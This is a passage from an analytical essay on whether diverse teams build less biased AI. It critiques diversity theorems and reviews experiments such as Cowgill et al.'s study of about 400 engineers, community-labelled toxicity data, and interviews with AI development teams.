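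The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Thompson's own data gives his argument some support. Two of her ten best solvers use the steps 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6, which are the same cycle begun at different points, but the measure counts them as completely different. Together, the ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the random group she printed uses 19. One pair of groups isn't enough to settle the matter, but a group that can take almost any step has an obvious advantage over one that can't, and that wider range of steps can reasonably be called diversity.

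It is unclear how far the result extends beyond random values. In a random landscape, a good solution offers no clue about its neighbors, so the best solvers may just have step lengths that happen to suit that ring. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues criticize using these "best-performing agents" to argue against government by experts. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found that the result depends on how random the landscape is, and advise against reading it too broadly. Most AI projects are not like a random ring. For example, a data scientist who has found errors in one hospital's records has probably learned something that will help at the next.

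### From the theorems to an AI team

The theorem's conclusion is certain only where its assumptions hold, and an AI team departs from them in several ways. Page told readers of his 2007 book that the theorem was as true as 1 + 1 = 2, and the title of Boinodiris's article is equally confident.

In *Making the Difference*, Page bases his case on people with "diverse tools" for thinking. This differs from demographic diversity, which is variety in characteristics such as gender, ethnicity, age and disability. Demographic diversity may bring different tools or less correlated errors, but an equation can't establish that it does. An experiment with about 400 engineers has tested whether it does.

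Another difference is that a team usually builds one model. The lawyer, the store manager and the data scientist choose one set of data and one definition of a good employee, rather than each scoring every applicant and averaging the results. The diversity prediction theorem would apply if the supermarket averaged the scores of several separately built models, or if several people rated each old application and the team trained its model on the average ratings.

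Hong and Page's model is closer to how a team works, since colleagues improve one another's drafts. But its solvers recognize every improvement and never stop anyone from making one. The software engineers in Widder's study, by contrast, saw ethical problems but lacked the power to fix them.

The benefit of diversity also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarizes research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. Building an AI system involves both kinds of work. A diverse team may help estimate how many applicants a rule will exclude, but it can't replace someone who knows how to find a fault in the training code.

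The most serious difficulty for Boinodiris is that both results assume one agreed standard of success. Anyone can check a prediction of how many employees will stay for a year against the actual number. But people disagree about what fairness means, as Boinodiris points out, so they have no agreed standard for judging whether a model treats applicants fairly. One colleague might add an allowance for career breaks, and another might remove it so that the same rule applies to everyone. Each would think the model had improved, and they could keep reversing each other's changes indefinitely. Her article acknowledges that stakeholders "may have widely different interests and goals", but it doesn't consider how this affects the mathematical argument.

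An agreed standard can also be a bad one. If the supermarket judges its model by old ratings from managers who marked down mothers, a diverse crowd might predict those ratings very accurately, and the more accurate its predictions, the more closely they would reproduce the bias.

### What survives

Some of the argument survives. The philosopher Jacob Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases but thinks it contains an important mechanism, "baton-passing", in which one person carries on where another is stuck. He argues that this can work even when people bargain without sharing values. In the supermarket, for example, colleagues who disagree about allowances for career breaks might both welcome a box in which applicants can explain them. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative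 diversity* (2025) describes a model in which, under certain conditions, scientists with different standards reach more satisfying results than scientists with the same standards.

Hong and Page also showed that the best individuals don't make the best team for every task. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson compares assuming that they do to a track coach choosing the fastest runners for a relay, which is sensible for that task.

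Romaniega's three solvers illustrate this. Solvers 2 and 3 have the same individual score, 0.6875, so a test would rank them equally. If Solver 3 joins Solver 1, the pair still averages 0.75, because both get stuck at b. If Solver 2 joins instead, the pair always finds the best solution, because Solver 2 can move on from b. Similarly, a nurse who can't program may help a hospital's AI team more than another excellent programmer would, if she knows what the programmers are getting wrong and they let her change it.

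## Evidence on whether more diverse teams build less biased AI

Boinodiris also argues that people's blind spots affect which data they choose for training an AI system, and that the system then reproduces those blind spots. On Pondering AI, she compared models to a mirror that reflects our biases. If a small group of similar people chooses the data, she expects the results to reflect whatever that group took for granted.

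Most of Boinodiris's examples are pictures. She told the Infosys Knowledge Institute in an interview that she heard two of them at a Girl Scout summit at Duke University. One came from the girl whose picture of a Nepalese village had blond children in it. Another girl's family had uploaded photos of themselves to a program that redraws people in different ways. It showed her father and brothers as cowboys, presidents and astronauts, but showed the girl, her sisters and her mother "in various states of undress".

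An image generator produces a different picture each time, so a single picture could be a fluke. Boinodiris therefore also cites tests by the London Interdisciplinary School, in which statisticians asked a generator for pictures of a typical doctor, chief executive, prisoner, caregiver and terrorist, and measured which genders, ethnicities and skin colors appeared. They also asked for a Barbie doll from each country. By her account, the South American dolls all had fair skin and blond hair, the German one wore something like an SS uniform, and several of the African ones held machine guns.

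These outputs are plainly biased. Boinodiris concluded that the problem comes from "who is deciding what training data to use", but the pictures don't show that. She didn't say who built the generators, and she had no generator from a more varied team for comparison. A varied team that trained its generator on the same internet pictures might have got the same blond children. Or the builders might have noticed the problem and released the generator anyway.

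Biased systems and unrepresentative teams could also have a common cause. The AI Now Institute (2023), which studies the social effects of AI, calls the industry's lack of diversity and the bias in its systems "two manifestations of the same problem", which it traces to a history of discrimination. If that is right, unrepresentative teams and biased systems would often occur together even if making a team more diverse did little to reduce bias in the system it builds.

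People can also disagree about which pictures are biased, and counting faces by skin color can't settle that disagreement. Interviewer Kate Bevan mentioned that Google's model had generated a picture of a black pope, which some people welcomed as progress and others thought was terrible because, they said, all popes had been white.

### Two figures about AI projects

Boinodiris claims that well over 70% of the effort of building a model goes into choosing data. If true, this would make the first step of her argument more important, but the work that takes the most effort doesn't necessarily have the most influence on the model. The supermarket's staff might spend months tidying up old personnel records, while most of the bias comes from their ten-minute decision to treat managers' ratings as the measure of a good employee.

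Her other figure, that 85% of AI projects fail, is only loosely related to bias. She gave three reasons for the failures: nobody tied the investment to the organization's mission or strategy, the organization lacked skills and talent, and people didn't trust the models. Bias could be one cause of the distrust, but a biased system can also succeed by these standards. The supermarket's ranking software, for example, might fit the company's strategy, save money and please its managers while ranking mothers lower.

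She also didn't define failure, which could mean anything from an abandoned trial to a product that loses money. Neither figure is evidence about who should be on a team.

### An experiment with about 400 engineers

To find out whether the people or the data cause the bias, researchers need to vary them separately. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's math ability from the kind of personal details found on a job application, using training data from an OECD survey of adult skills. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 other people, producing 8.2 million predictions. The researchers could check these against the people's actual scores on a standardized math test.

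The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased | None |
| 2 | Representative | None |
| 3 | Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Biased | The same reminder, and a simple guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) called the biased data a "dataset of convenience" in the plan they registered for the experiment. It contained people who fit stereotypes about who is good at math, so a program trained on it could learn to underrate women. The engineers had a reason to correct this, because students' grades and freelancers' bonuses depended on how accurately they predicted the scores of a representative group. The researchers also tested the programs with pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, so that any gap between the two predictions had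 to come from gender.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias. Engineers with representative data did better partly because they spent more hours on their programs and responded more to incentives. This extra effort accounted for one-third of the benefit of better data.

The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. They also found none for engineers who showed little unconscious bias on a psychological test about gender and careers. This is the most direct evidence against a simple version of Boinodiris's argument, in which someone from a disadvantaged group notices what others miss and fixes it. There is no sign that women who received data that was unfair to women noticed and fixed the problem more than men did.

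The experiment did not prove that there was no difference. The published summary includes no margin of error for this result, and only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, which is roughly 20 people, or five in each group. That is far too few to learn much about them.

Another finding is more favorable to diverse teams. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially those of the same gender, so averaging two men's predictions did little to cancel out their mistakes. Men's and women's predictions were equally good individually, but their errors were uncorrelated, so averaging a man's prediction with a woman's improved the result. Demographic diversity thus produced the effect that the formula describes, though no theorem could have guaranteed that it would.

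But the experiment's evidence for diversity is about the accuracy of combined predictions. It doesn't show that mixed teams treat women more fairly, since averaging can't remove a bias against women that both programs share.

VentureBeat corrected its headline and article after misinterpreting the findings. Judging by the page's web address, the original headline said that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias. The corrected article still concludes that more diverse teams will reduce "compounding biases", although the researchers studied individuals and found the benefit of diversity in their prediction errors.

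The reminder made programs more accurate, but mainly by making their predictions less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and that group's programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. So a team may need someone who knows how to correct skewed data, such as a good statistician, as well as someone who points it out.

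About 80% of the participants were from a machine-learning bootcamp at a university. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, though 31% had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The other participants were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. Everyone did the same task alone, and the researchers combined the predictions afterward. The one-third figure is the only effect size in the summary. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to this setting.

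### If the data is to blame, who chose it?

Boinodiris could fairly reply that the engineers had to use data the researchers chose, while her argument is about who makes that choice. If biased data causes most of the bias, then whoever selects and questions the data has more influence over fairness than whoever writes the program. The experiment supports the last step of her argument, that biased data leads to biased models, but it did not test whether a different group of people would have chosen different data.

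Some evidence suggests that different people would at least produce different data. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied the labels that programs use to learn which online posts are toxic. They recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each post, they collected three ratings from members of the group it was about and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

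Outsiders more often found a post toxic when members of the group it was about thought it was harmless than the other way around, especially if the post was about women, Jews or LGBTQ people. With posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. A team therefore can't solve the problem just by being stricter, since it might then delete posts that the people it wants to protect don't mind.

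The choice of raters also affected the finished programs. Existing moderation tools agreed with the targeted groups' judgments only 63.6% of the time on average. When Suvarna and colleagues trained a small model on those groups' ratings, it did 5.5% better than OpenAI's o4-mini. They counted the groups' own ratings as the correct answers, so the result shows that a model can learn the views of the people who label its data, but doesn't prove that those views are right. The posts were machine-written, and real users may write differently.

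Huang, Liao and Siddarth (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, gathered principles from the public for how a language model should behave and trained a model on them. That model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on an AI developer's principles, and it did equally well on tests of language and math. The study is close to what Boinodiris wants from participation because it measures the model and not just how people felt about being consulted. But it is only one comparison, and it doesn't show whether another public would have chosen equally good principles.

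In both projects, outsiders improved the result without joining the engineering team. A company could hire raters from affected communities and still have an all-male team of programmers. The projects are therefore good evidence for consulting the people affected, but weaker evidence for changing who is on the engineering team. Boinodiris could answer that a homogeneous team is less likely to think of consulting anyone. That is plausible, but neither project tested it.

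Even a team that asks the right questions may not have better data. If the supermarket has only its managers' old ratings, a sociologist can explain why they are unfair to mothers, but she can't produce fair ones. She would make a difference only if the company were willing to pay for a new measure of good work or give up on the software.

### What happens inside teams

For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people from four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. One project was a program to translate sign language. A participant said that having someone from the deaf community on the project "completely changed the way we worked", and another recalled that a deaf colleague had made the team reconsider how people would interact with the software. A third participant's team revised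 a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

Unlike the experiment with engineers, these stories are about people who had some say over the data and the design. They make it believable that the right person can prevent a particular mistake. But they don't show how often this happens, or whether a less diverse team would have found the same problem by testing its product on deaf users. De Souza Santos and colleagues didn't measure the bias of the finished systems or compare them with those of more uniform teams.

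The interviewees also mentioned no conflict or tension due to diversity, although other researchers have found both in software teams. De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that participants may have given socially acceptable answers because they weren't anonymous and the subject was reducing bias, which people are expected to favor.

*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) reports similar testimony from practitioners, who said that homogeneous teams often struggled to recognize bias, particularly against groups that had no one on the team. The study lists this separately from a failure to consider the diversity of a system's users. The distinction is useful because a team's own diversity doesn't determine whether it studies its users carefully.

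Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, tried to measure how diversity affects people working together. They randomly paired 54 software students and asked each pair to plan an imaginary bank's AI system for approving loans. The pairs rated 24 proposed features from "do not implement" to "high priority". Eight features promoted fairness, eight threatened it, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighborhoods, and eight were neutral.

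Afterward, the researchers compared the 13 pairs that had at least one LGBTQ member with the 14 pairs in which both students were heterosexual. The table shows the average number of decisions per pair.

| Decision | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a fair feature top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Rejected an unfair feature (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total of these two (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
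| Rejected a fair feature or gave an unfair one top priority (out of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The pairs with an LGBTQ member were better at rejecting unfair features but worse at promoting fair ones. Overall they were ahead by less than half a decision out of 16. The researchers ran no statistical tests because there were so few pairs, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance. They had also asked about gender, race, disability and other characteristics, but chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation because it divided them into groups of similar size.

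The title, *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, therefore overstates the result. The students never built a system, so nobody knows whether their choices would have made one fairer. The results also suggest that one kind of team might be better at spotting harm while another is quicker to support improvements, but confirming this would take a much larger experiment.

None of these studies compared teams with different mixes of professions. Cowgill and colleagues studied only engineers, and Magalhães and colleagues studied only software students. The people interviewed in Brazil and Portugal were data scientists, designers, testers, programmers, researchers and a manager. Some of them valued the help of domain specialists, but their opinions don't show whether adding a lawyer or a psychologist makes a model less biased.

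Researchers could test whether more diverse teams build less biased AI by giving teams the same budget and problem and letting them choose their own data. Some teams would consist only of engineers, while in others a nurse or social worker would replace one engineer. The researchers would need to vary gender and ethnicity separately from profession, then measure the finished models' errors for different groups of people. They could also record which objections each team raised and which ones changed the model, to find out whether the non-engineers had any influence.
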